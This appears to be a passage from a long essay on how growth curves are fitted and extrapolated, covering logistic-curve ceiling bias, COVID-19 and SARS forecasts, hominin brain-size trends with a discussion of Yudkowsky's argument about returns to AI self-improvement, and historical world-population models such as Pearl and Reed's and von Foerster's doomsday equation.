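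Forecasts of "peak oil" show the pattern outside simulations. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Since then, as Sandberg and colleagues document, forecasters have repeatedly announced that the peak was near while production went on rising. (In the 1920s, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed had already fitted ceilings to populations that later outgrew them.)

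To offset the bias, Modis fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis replied to critics that this was within the expected margin of error. That is fair, but a margin that wide makes the forecast hard to refute.

### Epidemics that slow down

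Growth in a real epidemic can also slow without nearing a ceiling. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled COVID-19 in Spain with equations in which healthy people enter and leave confinement. In this model, confinement always slows growth. If it is strict enough, active cases peak and then fall. If it isn't, they keep growing exponentially, but more slowly, until the disease starts to run out of people to infect. The early slowdown looks much the same in both cases.

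Castro and colleagues used daily data on Spain's Covid-19 epidemic from 1 to 29 March 2020 to estimate a 26% chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak. Their 95% range for the following weeks included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. The epidemic peaked around 18 April, but Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the outcome doesn't show whether 26% was a good estimate.

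They also fitted the model to error-free artificial data, generated with settings under which confinement fails. The fit still allowed a wide spread of futures and gave a 3% chance that confinement would succeed. Three perfect readings determine a logistic curve if they are known to be perfect, but this method had to estimate the amount of noise along with everything else, as a forecaster with real data must.

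The ceiling becomes easier to estimate after growth passes its turning point, but not immediately. In the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, according to *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, an S-curve model could detect each of the three turning points only 5 to 10 days after it happened. One day after the last turning point, the model estimated a final total of 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271, and by 6 June it had settled at 249, just outside the original range.

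### How the fitting method tilts the answer

Curve-fitting programs usually minimize the total squared error. The analyst decides whether to measure the errors on the raw values or on their logarithms, and this choice can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Suppose a series doubles nine times, from 1 to 512, and a curve misses each of the ten readings by 10%. On raw values, the last reading contributes 75% of the total squared error, and the last two contribute 94%. On logarithms, all ten contribute equally, because a 10% error counts the same at any size.

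Suppose the series is a perfect exponential except that the last reading is 20% too low, 410 instead of 512. The best logistic fit has a ceiling of roughly 850 if we measure errors on raw values, and roughly 1,750 if we measure them on logarithms, even though the true series has no ceiling. The fit on raw values still accounts for more than 99.9% of the variation.

Faranda and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in real data. When they fitted logistic curves to French COVID-19 cases from 4 to 20 March 2020, leaving out the earliest days changed the forecast much less than leaving out the latest ones. They then replaced the last reading with random values that typically differed from it by 20%, and repeated this 100 times for each of three countries. The forecasts for the United Kingdom, which was still early in its epidemic, spread too widely to be useful. Those for Italy, which was further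 along, spread less. Changing the first or middle reading in the same way barely affected the forecasts.

All the conflicting French fits had an R² above 0.99, meaning that each curve accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the data. The confidence band around each fit was no wider than the line on the chart.

Raw values are the better scale when errors have the same absolute size throughout, and logarithms are better when errors grow in proportion to the quantity. Castro and colleagues used logarithms so that the latest days wouldn't dominate. Modis, by contrast, usually gets his highest ceiling by giving recent readings more weight. This is reasonable if those readings are accurate, because they contain most of the information about a ceiling. When the two scales give very different ceilings, the data probably haven't determined the ceiling.

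A logistic curve has three constants, one more than an exponential. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinite ceiling, so the best logistic fit to past data can never be worse than the best exponential fit. It will nearly always be slightly better, because the third constant can absorb some of the noise. This is called over-fitting, and it gets worse with more flexible formulas. In *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) collected 29 growth formulas that forecasters had recommended and tested them on simulated data. They found it easier to identify a class of possible formulas than to pick the best one, and they recommended combining forecasts.

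A fair comparison should therefore penalise extra constants. Under one common penalty, the Akaike information criterion, an added constant is justified only if it raises the natural logarithm of the data's probability under the model by more than 1. The other approach is to fit the curves to part of the data and see which one better predicts the rest. For a forecast, the held-back readings should be the latest ones, because filling a gap in the middle of a record is much easier than extending it. Neither method can make up for information the data lack. If the whole record lies below 5% of the ceiling, both curves will predict the held-back readings about equally well.

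### What does help

An estimate of the ceiling from outside the growth data helps most, because we can then calculate the current level as a share of it. A disease, for example, can't infect more people than there are. In the simplest models, it starts to die out once a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. Faranda and colleagues cite an early R₀ estimate of 2.68 for COVID-19 in Wuhan, which puts that threshold at 63% of the population.

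An outside limit may still be far above the level where growth stops. The logistic curve that Faranda and colleagues fitted to China's first wave levelled off at about 81,000 recorded cases, a tiny share of the population, because people were confined and many infections went unrecorded. Even a forecast with the right ceiling can be wrong about when growth will reach it. Armstrong suggests extending the exponential up to the known ceiling and then making an informed guess about how far the real curve will lag behind the exponential.

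The growth rate is more informative once it has fallen a long way. Over the three doublings from 1% to 8% of its ceiling, a logistic quantity's growth rate drops by 7%, which noise could easily hide. Over the three doublings from 10% to 80%, the rate drops by 78%. A decline that large and steady would be hard to dismiss as measurement error. But it indicates a ceiling only if the rate is approaching zero at a definite size, and not levelling off at a slower exponential rate, as in Castro's model.

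Knowing the mechanism can partly make up for limited data. Sandberg and colleagues tested this by estimating the ceiling of a curve from five noisy readings taken before its inflection point. The true ceiling was 1. Over 500 trials, the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The improvement is smaller than it appears from those averages, because the estimates also varied more when the growth rate was known, with a standard deviation of 0.19 instead of 0.14. The method also started by treating every ceiling from 0 to 2 as equally likely, and the middle of that range happens to be the true ceiling.

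Knowing what slows growth is more useful than knowing the growth rate, because early data already give a fair idea of the rate. Before fitting an S-curve, Modis asks for something that multiplies and a limited resource that it competes for. The way the limit acts also indicates whether a fitted ceiling is likely to be too low or too high. Sandberg and colleagues would normally treat a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a minimum, but they would treat it as a maximum if the damping is already strong while the quantity is small.

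## Hominid cranial capacity

Nobody disputes that hominin brains grew. The trend line that Gingerich fitted to 233 fossils rises by about thirteen times the standard deviation of brain size among living people. But palaeoanthropologists have argued for fifty years over whether the growth was steady, accelerating or stepwise.

One reason is that cranial capacity multiplied so little. In the supplement to the same study, Gingerich fitted a constant growth rate to each of the fourteen earlier datasets. The highest rate, 0.454 natural-logarithm units per million years, comes from 99 fossils that Kenneth Beals and colleagues compiled in 1984. It implies a doubling time of about 1.5 million years (0.693 / 0.454), so the 2.49 million years those fossils span contain 1.6 doublings. The merged series has a slightly lower rate of 0.416 and a doubling time of 1.7 million years. At that rate, a species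 with a brain of 1,000 ml gains a hundredth of a millilitre per generation.

### Errors in volume, date and sampling

Each point in the record combines an estimated volume with an estimated age. Carmen de Miguel and Maciej Henneberg, whose data Gingerich reused, found 606 published brain size estimates for 243 fossils. The standard error of a fossil's age is usually 5 to 8 percent of the age, or about 100,000 years in the middle of the record. Some errors are far larger. Beals and colleagues dated the Taung skull, an *Australopithecus* from South Africa, to 800,000 years ago, which put its 440 ml brain among brains about twice its size.

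Even a perfectly measured skull may not be typical of its species. In a nineteenth-century sample of 906 people, brains weighed 1,306 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 130 grams. If earlier species varied as much, a single skull could be 20% above or below its species' average. *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026) lists sixteen fossil species, seven of which have only one measured braincase.

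The choice of species also affects the trend. Gingerich left out the heavy-jawed relatives of *Australopithecus*, along with *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, two late species with brains of about 545 and 417 ml. That is reasonable in a study of our own ancestry, but a series restricted to a lineage we know ended with large brains will show cleaner growth than the whole family did.

### How much of the growth is body size

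Larger animals generally have larger brains, and later hominins were mostly larger than earlier ones. The averages in *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* can be used to estimate how much the increase in body size contributed to the increase in cranial capacity.

| Species | Average age (million years) | Cranial capacity | Body mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.23 | 457 ml | 43.7 kg |
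| *Homo habilis* | 1.82 | 609 ml | 36.8 kg |
| *Homo erectus* | 0.96 | 949 ml | 61.6 kg |
| Fossil *Homo sapiens* | 0.04 | 1,469 ml | 65.4 kg |

Among living primates other than humans, brain size rises roughly with body mass to the power 0.8. *Homo erectus* was 67% heavier than *Homo habilis*, which would predict a brain 51% larger. Its brain was actually 56% larger, so nearly all of the increase could have come with the larger body. Over the whole table, cranial capacity rose 3.2-fold while body mass rose by half. Body mass accounts for a factor of about 1.4, leaving a 2.3-fold increase, or 1.2 doublings, beyond what body mass predicts.

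The exponent is debatable. Within the genus *Homo*, *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* gives a slope of 1.27, which would leave slightly less than one doubling. That slope comes partly from the growth we are trying to explain, so correcting with it risks removing too much. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, analysed 4,679 animal species and found that the relationship is curved, with brain size rising less steeply among larger animals, so no single exponent is correct for every hominin. Body mass is also harder to estimate than brain size, because it is usually inferred from the dimensions of a few bones. The average for *Homo habilis* comes from only eight estimates.

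### Half a century of curve fitting

In 1973 Lestrel and Read used regression to describe how hominid cranial capacity had changed over time. Blumenberg (1978), in *Hominid ECV* (endocranial volume) *versus time*, concluded that regression on the available data could not show which model was right. In 1981 Godfrey and Jacobs compared gradual, autocatalytic and punctuational models in a paper they called "a cautionary tale". In an autocatalytic model, growth promotes further growth, as would happen if larger brains created conditions that favoured still larger ones. In a punctuational model, brain size jumps and then stays nearly constant for a long time.

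Henneberg nevertheless fitted a smooth accelerating curve to 144 specimens from 3.2 million to 15,000 years ago, and he and Miguel later used the same kind of curve for their larger collection. The curve is doubly exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If N is cranial capacity and t is time, it has the form

ln N = A + Be^(kt)

where A, B and k are positive constants. It rises faster than any exponential but, unlike a hyperbola, is finite at every date. Henneberg explained the acceleration by positive feedback between biology and culture. Better tools and social learning made large brains more useful, and larger brains in turn produced better tools and more learning.

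His evidence for the fit was that the fossils varied less around the curve than living people vary around their own average. This is a weak test of the curve's shape. It shows that a smooth curve is compatible with the data, but with fewer than two doublings and this much noise, many other smooth curves could also pass. A good fit also doesn't identify the cause. The feedback is plausible, but a changing climate that gradually strengthened selection for large brains could have produced the same upward-bending curve.

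The doubly exponential curve has one clear advantage over a plain exponential, in that it levels off at a minimum size far enough back in time, when its second term vanishes. A plain exponential has no minimum, so extending Gingerich's trend line back to seven million years ago gives a brain of 77 ml. The few fossils from that period had brains more than four times as large, so the growth rate must have been much lower before the 3.2 million years that his series covers.

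### Steps, phases and acceleration

Average hominid brain size can rise steadily even if no single species changes. *Through Time and Across Traits* describes the view of the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge that each hominid species stayed much the same, while species with larger brains outlasted those with smaller ones.

Later studies divided the trend between these two sources. Shultz and colleagues (2012) found a mixture of sudden steps and gradual change within species. Du and colleagues (2018) described the overall trend as gradual and attributed 64% or 88% of it to change within lineages, depending on how finely the fossils are divided into species. If specialists classify two successive forms as one species, the change between them counts as growth within it.

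Gingerich avoided this problem by ignoring species and comparing rates of change over different lengths of time. The fossils have 98 distinct ages, which give 4,747 usable pairs of ages. For each pair, he divided the change in brain size by the number of generations between the two. If brain size changes steadily in one direction, the rate is the same over short and long intervals. If it wanders at random, net change grows with the square root of time, so the rate falls as the interval lengthens. If it only fluctuates around a fixed level, the rate falls faster, in inverse proportion to the interval. On a log-log plot of rate against interval, the three patterns have slopes of 0, −0.5 and −1.

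The raw series has a slope of −0.71, which is between the values expected for random wandering and for no lasting change. Gingerich grouped the fossils into periods of 100,000 years, roughly the precision of their dates, and found four phases. Brain size was nearly constant from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, was nearly constant again until 0.7 million years ago, and then rose until about 10,000 years ago.

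The overall pattern of these phases is more robust than their labels as growth or plateau, which depend on the period length used. With periods of 50,000 years, both growth phases become indistinguishable from random wandering. With periods of 200,000 years, the growth phases remain but the plateaus look random. The boundaries between phases are also uncertain, and the first rise could have started anywhere between about 2.3 and 1.7 million years ago. Gingerich found no simple explanation for the phases in the records of climate, other animals or hominin behaviour.

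*Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (Weber, 2023) goes further back, using 193 fossils from the last 7.3 million years. Weber saw two bends in the data and used a program to fit three connected straight lines and date the points where they meet. The growth rates below follow from his equations.

| Period (years ago) | Cranial capacity | Gain per million years | Growth rate per million years |
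|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 million to 2.1 million | 330 to 460 ml | 25 ml | 8% falling to 5% |
| 2.1 million to 113,000 | 460 to 1,317 ml | 431 ml | 94% falling to 33% |
| 113,000 to 10,000 | 1,317 to 1,499 ml | 1,765 ml | 134% falling to 118% |

The rates fall within each period only because the fits are straight lines in millilitres. The jumps between periods are more informative, especially the first, when the growth rate rose about seventeenfold. An exponential would also bend upwards on Weber's chart, but much less sharply. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* also reports a steep upturn in brain size relative to the body, but dates it to about 2.5 million years ago, when *Homo* appeared.

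Weber's second jump is less certain. The standard error of its date is 64,000 years, and the total gain after it, 182 ml, is only slightly more than the standard deviation among the late *Homo* skulls. His lines also lack the plateau that Gingerich found between 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago. Three straight lines allow only two bends, and one was already at 2.1 million years, so the method could hardly have shown the plateau.

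Neither version fits any of the four simple growth laws, because under those laws a given size always has the same growth rate. Brains of about 460 ml barely grew for a very long time, then grew quickly from the same size. If Gingerich's second plateau is real, larger brains later stopped growing for some 800,000 years and then started again. Neither a hyperbola nor an S-curve with one ceiling can produce this pattern, although two S-curves in succession could. Brains seem to have grown in steps, triggered by something other than brain size.

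Some recent work still supports a smoother acceleration. Püschel and colleagues collected 285 cranial capacities and 431 body mass estimates. They split each fossil's age into the average age of its species, which captures differences between species, and its distance from that average, which captures change within a species. After allowing for body mass and ancestry, they found that brain size grew over time within species, but they found no separate trend between species. Differences between species were associated with body mass instead. Du and colleagues had also found that most of the growth took place within lineages. Both results count against the idea that brain size stayed the same within each species.

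Püschel and colleagues found that cranial capacity grew faster within later species, and fastest among Neanderthals. To allow for uncertainty, they repeated every analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible family trees, which makes the result fairly robust to any one disputed skull. Still, 184 of the 285 skulls had no body mass estimate of their own, so the team drew one from the range for the species. Only eight species had more than ten fossils.

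Dating errors may account for some of the acceleration. Each fossil's age was drawn at random from its possible range, and random errors in age flatten a trend over time. Older fossils usually have wider ranges, so this would flatten the trends of early species more than those of later ones. Several later species also existed for less time, and Gingerich's comparison shows that measured rates tend to be higher over short intervals.

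*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* compares four models of how brain size relative to the body evolved in hominins, using the small-sample Akaike criterion (lower is better). A model with a directional trend and acceleration scored −23.4, against −17.6 for a trend without acceleration and −14.6 for random wandering. This is decent evidence that change was concentrated late, but it does not favour a smooth curve over a series of jumps with the largest near the end.

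Hominid brain growth may also not have been a single process. Tattersall and colleagues argue that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo* at around the same time. In their view, the trend was very irregular, and its cause must lie in something those lineages shared. If they are right, a curve fitted to all the fossils averages the growth of several lineages.

### Whether brains have stopped growing

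Gingerich's series ends with a slight decrease after the last ice age. In a 2021 study, DeSilva and colleagues dated a decrease in human brain size to about 3,000 years ago. Drawing a comparison with ants, they suggested that people in complex societies could rely more on shared knowledge and group decisions, and so needed smaller brains. Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the data and found no such decrease. They think human brain size has probably been stable for the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed. That also conflicts with Weber's last line, which rises steeply until 10,000 years ago. The specialists disagree about whether brain size most recently rose, fell or stayed the same, but none of them finds continued growth in the last 10,000 years.

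A halt could mean that brains had reached a ceiling, perhaps set by energy or childbirth. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and the Natural History Museum in London notes that larger brains need a lot of energy. A baby's head also has to fit through the mother's pelvis.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, doubts that the birth canal limits average brain size to its present level. Some people have much larger heads than others and their mothers survived, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. A standard deviation of 10% implies that about one person in forty has a brain at least 20% larger than average. Because there was plenty of variation for selection to act on, Yudkowsky infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong in recent evolution. On that reading, brains stopped growing where the disadvantages of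 a larger brain matched the advantages, and that point could move if either changed.

The earlier plateau is another reason not to treat the current one as permanent. An observer 800,000 years ago, with Gingerich's data up to that date, would have seen brain size rise and then stay level for 700,000 years. A logistic curve would have fitted those data well but predicted a ceiling that was far too low.

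### From brain size to intelligence

Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI), used brain growth to ask what happens when a mind gets more computing power. He wanted to know whether an AI that keeps using its abilities to improve itself would run into sharply diminishing returns.

His argument starts from the body's limited supply of energy, which is divided among the brain, the immune system and other uses. In a species near evolutionary equilibrium, a little extra energy should bring the same reproductive benefit in each use. If one use were clearly better, selection would shift energy towards it. Now suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If additional thinking brought hardly any benefit, or if additional neurons hardly improved thinking, selection would shift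 the saved energy to other uses and the brain would shrink.

Over hominin evolution, brains grew larger and used more energy. Yudkowsky concludes that better "algorithms", meaning better ways of organising the brain's activity, made additional brain tissue more valuable. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, where cheaper lighting can lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

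He also argues that most of the difference between human and chimpanzee abilities must come from how the brain is organised. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it sooner. Yet the human brain is, by his figure, only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a hundred times. This is evidence against the claim that each step in intelligence always requires exponentially more computing power.

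Yudkowsky cautions that the argument shows the sign of the returns but hardly anything about their size. It also involves two returns, from brain tissue to thinking and from thinking to surviving offspring, and fossil evidence cannot separate them. He therefore considers it pointless to forecast AI from growth in computing power alone, because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of computing power can achieve.

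Several findings weaken the link between brain size and intelligence that this argument depends on. Henneberg (1998), in *Evolution of the Human Brain*, points out that the brains of horses and their relatives also tripled over about the same period, with no known sign that the animals became more intelligent. But fossil horses left no tools, so we would be unlikely to know if they had. The comparison still shows that a tripling of brain size is not in itself unusual enough to prove a large increase in intelligence.

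Henneberg adds that among living people brain size and intelligence are very weakly related, if at all. Yudkowsky uses a correlation of about 0.3 with IQ, which would mean brain size accounts for 9% of the variation, and even some of that could come from childhood nutrition or disease. *Homo floresiensis* had a brain the size of an australopithecine's, yet archaeologists have found stone tools and signs of butchery with its remains. Schoenemann, however, argues that absolute brain size does affect behaviour and that its growth probably gave hominins a more complex understanding of concepts. These positions are compatible if size matters but organisation matters more, as Yudkowsky believes.

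Another problem is that selection may not have favoured larger brains directly. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model of how brains and bodies develop and evolve, and it reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, brains expand without direct selection for brain size, because brain size is genetically correlated with the number of ovarian follicles close to ovulation, which selection does favour. The correlation arises only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and something like cumulative culture. If real brains grew this way, their growth doesn't establish that the benefits of extra brain tissue outweighed its drawbacks, and Yudkowsky's investment argument loses its main premise. Reproducing the outcome doesn't prove that evolution took this route,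 but the model is a serious alternative. Some of the growth may also have come with larger bodies, which raises a milder form of the same doubt.

Other critics accept that humans made an enormous leap but deny that it can happen again. They argue that in most fields, each equal improvement takes a doubling of resources. A chess program, for example, gains roughly the same number of rating points each time its computing power doubles. Humans seem to be an exception, because a brain three times larger took them from almost no symbolic thought to language and mathematics. On this account, the chimpanzee brain was already extremely powerful in perception, movement and social reasoning but lacked one component, and adding it released abilities that were already nearly in place. The critics say that engineers have worked on every promising part of AI, so no comparable gap remains.

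The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic, so each equal gain in rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. The claim about gaps is also hard to check in advance. Nobody examining an ape six million years ago would have noticed that it lacked symbolic thought, since it was a complete and successful animal. People or present AI systems could lack something equally hard to notice. Still, the argument gives a good reason not to extrapolate from the human case, because we can't infer a rate of return from a single leap with an unknown cause.

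### Culture kept growing

Human achievements have grown since the last ice age without a matching increase in brain size. World population and output have each doubled more than ten times since 10,000 BCE, while average brain size either stayed about the same or fell.

Weber's explanation is that culture is a second system of inheritance alongside genes. A genetic improvement can pass only from parents to children, but a better tool or method can spread between unrelated people within one generation, and people can also improve it deliberately. Humans can therefore fly and dive without having evolved the bodies for it. Weber thinks brain size and culture advanced roughly together for most of the last two million years. His fitted line for brain size is still rising when it ends 10,000 years ago, so the two must have diverged after that.

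Culture has no growth curve to compare with the fossils because, as Weber acknowledges, there is no scale on which to measure an early hand axe against an ivory figurine. Population and output are imperfect substitutes, but they grew so much that the imperfection doesn't matter here. A forecaster in 10,000 BCE who treated brain size as a limit on human achievement would have been badly wrong, because the number of people and the stock of knowledge could still grow. Extending the brain's growth curve would also have given a wrong forecast of brain size.

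## World population

World population has doubled about sixteen times since 1 million BCE, ten times as often as hominid brain size, so its growth law is much easier to identify. Researchers have fitted exponential, logistic and hyperbolic curves to it. Each kind matched the figures available at the time, but its forecasts later proved badly wrong.

### A constant growth rate

An exponential forecast fails when the growth rate changes, and the growth rate of population rose for most of history. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) lists estimates of 545 million people in 1600 and 900 million in 1800, which imply growth of 0.25% a year. At that rate, world population would have reached 1.3 billion in 1960, but it reached 3 billion. Fowler (1982) points out in *Social Enhancement of World Population Growth* that the only remedy is to readjust the growth rate every year,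 which amounts to giving up the exponential law.

Extrapolating from the 1960s gives an error in the opposite direction. Population was then growing by 2.0% a year. At that rate it would have reached 10.1 billion by 2020, but it was actually about 7.8 billion.

### Ceilings that moved

Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, fitted a logistic curve to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910. In its final form, the curve was

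N = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32e^(−0.0313x))

where N is the population in millions and x is the number of years since 1780. The ceiling is 197 million and the inflection point falls in 1914. The 1910 census had counted 92 million people, 47% of that ceiling.

The forecast for 1930 was within 0.3% of the census, but the one for 1940 was almost 4% too high. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, therefore fitted a new curve to all the censuses up to 1940, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The census figures here come from Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*.

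| Year | 1920 curve (millions) | 1940 curve (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

The population passed both ceilings in the 1960s. The three extra censuses had made the forecast worse, because growth was unusually slow in the 1930s and the new curve treated this as a sign that the ceiling was near. Pearl and colleagues admitted that they could not tell whether the 1940 count was a minor fluctuation or the start of a new trend, and hoped to settle the question in 1950. (Pearl died five days before the article appeared.)

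They had always said that the curve would hold only if the conditions of growth, including economic and social ones, did not change seriously. That condition is reasonable, but nobody can check in advance whether it will be met. It also explains why Modis's rule for simulated curves fails here, since the rule assumes that the curve is logistic and that its ceiling stays fixed. Under the rule, with accurate data covering about half the curve, a fitted ceiling of 197 million should have meant a true ceiling of at most about 247 million, but the United States passed that level by 1990.

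Texas A&M also fits a logistic curve to the censuses from 1790 to 2000. Its ceiling is 443 million, more than twice Pearl and Reed's. The curve matches the recent data better than the early data. It gives 7.8 million people in 1790, twice the 3.9 million the census counted.

*Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model* (Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel, 1996) explains why ceilings for human populations keep moving. Fruit flies in a bottle have a fixed amount of space and food, but people invent new ways to feed and house themselves. The paper therefore describes some populations as a sum of logistic curves. England had a medieval ceiling of 5 million, to which industrialisation added 48 million. Japan's population levelled off at 33 million under the Tokugawa shogunate, which kept out most Western technology, and a second curve then added 103 million.

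Sums of logistic curves describe the past well, but forecasters can fit a new curve only after it has begun. A forecaster in 1700 would have seen England's population close to its ceiling, with no sign of the tenfold increase that followed. Even the combined English ceiling of 53 million proved too low, since England had 56.5 million people at the 2021 census. For the United States, Marchetti and colleagues needed four overlapping curves to forecast a population of about 390 million in 2100. They called the exercise "acrobatic" and noted that other fits were equally good.

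They had more success with deaths and births, the two processes that determine population size. In Norway, a logistic curve closely follows the rise in life expectancy from 45 years towards 84. In Finland, another follows the fall in births per woman from 4.95 to 1.55, but only after they treat the baby boom of the 1940s and 1950s as a separate pulse. The earlier decline gave no sign of that pulse, and they concede that they can't use the method to predict whether another will come. They could not say whether world population faced runaway growth or a slow collapse.

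They also criticized professional demographers, with some justification. In 1951 the United Nations had forecast at most 3.6 billion people for 1980, when the actual number was 4.45 billion. But they themselves expected world population to reach 6 billion in 1997, while a 1986 UN forecast put it in 2000. It did so in 1999.

### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, argued that human populations could follow the opposite of the logistic law. Animals compete with each other for limited food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural hazards, and its growth rate may rise with its size. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and obtained

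N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%. It reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years either way.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
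| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For the start of 2026 the equation gives 205 billion people, about 25 times the actual number.

For more than thirty years, though, the real population was larger than the equation predicted. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. By then, however, population was growing more slowly than the equation predicted. It grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, compared with a predicted 1.6%. Both rates were about 1.9% in the 1970s, but in the 1980s population grew by 1.8% a year, compared with a predicted 2.4%. Because population was already above the curve, the slower growth took roughly another two decades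 to bring it below, and anyone who checked only the number of people during that time would have thought the law still held.

Von Foerster's group claimed that their law was remarkably stable. They calculated that, using population figures from their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date of doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about 10 years. These errors shrink mainly because the date gets closer. Each is about 14% to 25% of the time left until doomsday.

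TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. He and his colleagues were arguing for population control and wanted families to average slightly more than two children.

Fowler, who rediscovered the law independently, took it more literally. His version reached infinity in 2025 and predicted 5.7 billion people for 1990 and 8.0 billion for 2000. He expected lower fertility to reduce the 2000 figure, but only to 7.7 billion. The United Nations used what he called "essentially an exponential extrapolation" from the 1970s to forecast 5.3 billion for 1990 and 6.2 billion for 2000, which was almost exactly right. In 1982 Fowler saw nothing in the previous ten years to suggest the growth law had changed, although the growth rate had already peaked.

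Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used data up to 1998 and took account of the peak. Their formula reaches infinity in 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted this as a sign of an abrupt change to a new kind of growth, and thought the change had probably begun. The date is poorly determined. Curves ending in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all matched the recent acceleration, and a simple fit that estimated the date from the data gave 2078. They reached 2052 by adding oscillations that speed up as the date approaches. The oscillations add constants to the formula, which makes a close fit easier to obtain. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust von Foerster's equation, and shows that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well with a different exponent.

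The revised curve, which ends in 2078, still overestimated growth. It rises by about 80% between 1999 and 2020, while the real population grew by about 30%. As population growth slows, refitting a hyperbola will usually give a later end date, much as refitting a logistic curve gives a higher ceiling when growth continues.

### People, ideas and food

The economist Michael Kremer supplied an economic model of why more people should mean faster growth, which von Foerster's group had lacked. He starts by assuming that the amount of land is fixed and that output is AN^α, where A is the level of technology, N is the population and α is a constant between 0 and 1. Each extra worker adds less output than the one before, so income per person falls as population grows.

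Kremer then follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population grows when income is above some level m and shrinks when it is below. Population therefore settles where income per person equals m, which gives

N = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

With α at two thirds, Kremer's rough figure, a 10% improvement in technology eventually supports 33% more people, who are no richer than before.

The remaining step concerns ideas. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and inventing it costs the same however many people go on to use it. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many useful ideas, and the growth rate of technology is gN, where g measures inventiveness per person. The equation for N makes population grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

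growth rate of population = gN/(1−α)

This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent B of 1. Larger populations have more ideas, and better ideas let them feed more people, so the growth rate rises with population.

The model does not predict that large countries outgrow small ones, because ideas cross borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere. Separate evidence for the Malthusian step comes from Ashraf and Galor (2011), who found in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* that better technology before industrialisation led to larger populations but not to significantly richer ones.

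A hyperbolic fit can't show that this mechanism is correct, since the pair-counting model of Bellina and colleagues produces hyperbolic growth without any inventions. Kremer's account is more convincing because it makes predictions beyond the shape of the curve.

Kremer first tested the model on population data for 37 periods from 1 million BCE to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual population growth. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires.

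The result depends heavily on how he treated the data. When he gave longer periods more weight, population explained only 62% of the variation. When he used eleven evenly spaced periods instead, the slope doubled to 1.11. The errors also come in runs, with growth above the line from 1940 to 1970 and below it from 1970 to 1990. At 7.8 billion people, the line predicts growth of 4.1% a year, more than four times the actual rate in 2020. The regression is strong evidence that growth rates rose with population until the middle of the twentieth century, but not that they rose in exact proportion.

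Population and technology both increased over time, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Kremer considered a rival model in which existing technology speeds up further technological progress and the number of people makes no difference. That model matches the population record only if the feedback is so strong that the doubling of technology after the Second World War should have multiplied its growth rate by eight, and the actual growth rate did not rise by anything close to that.

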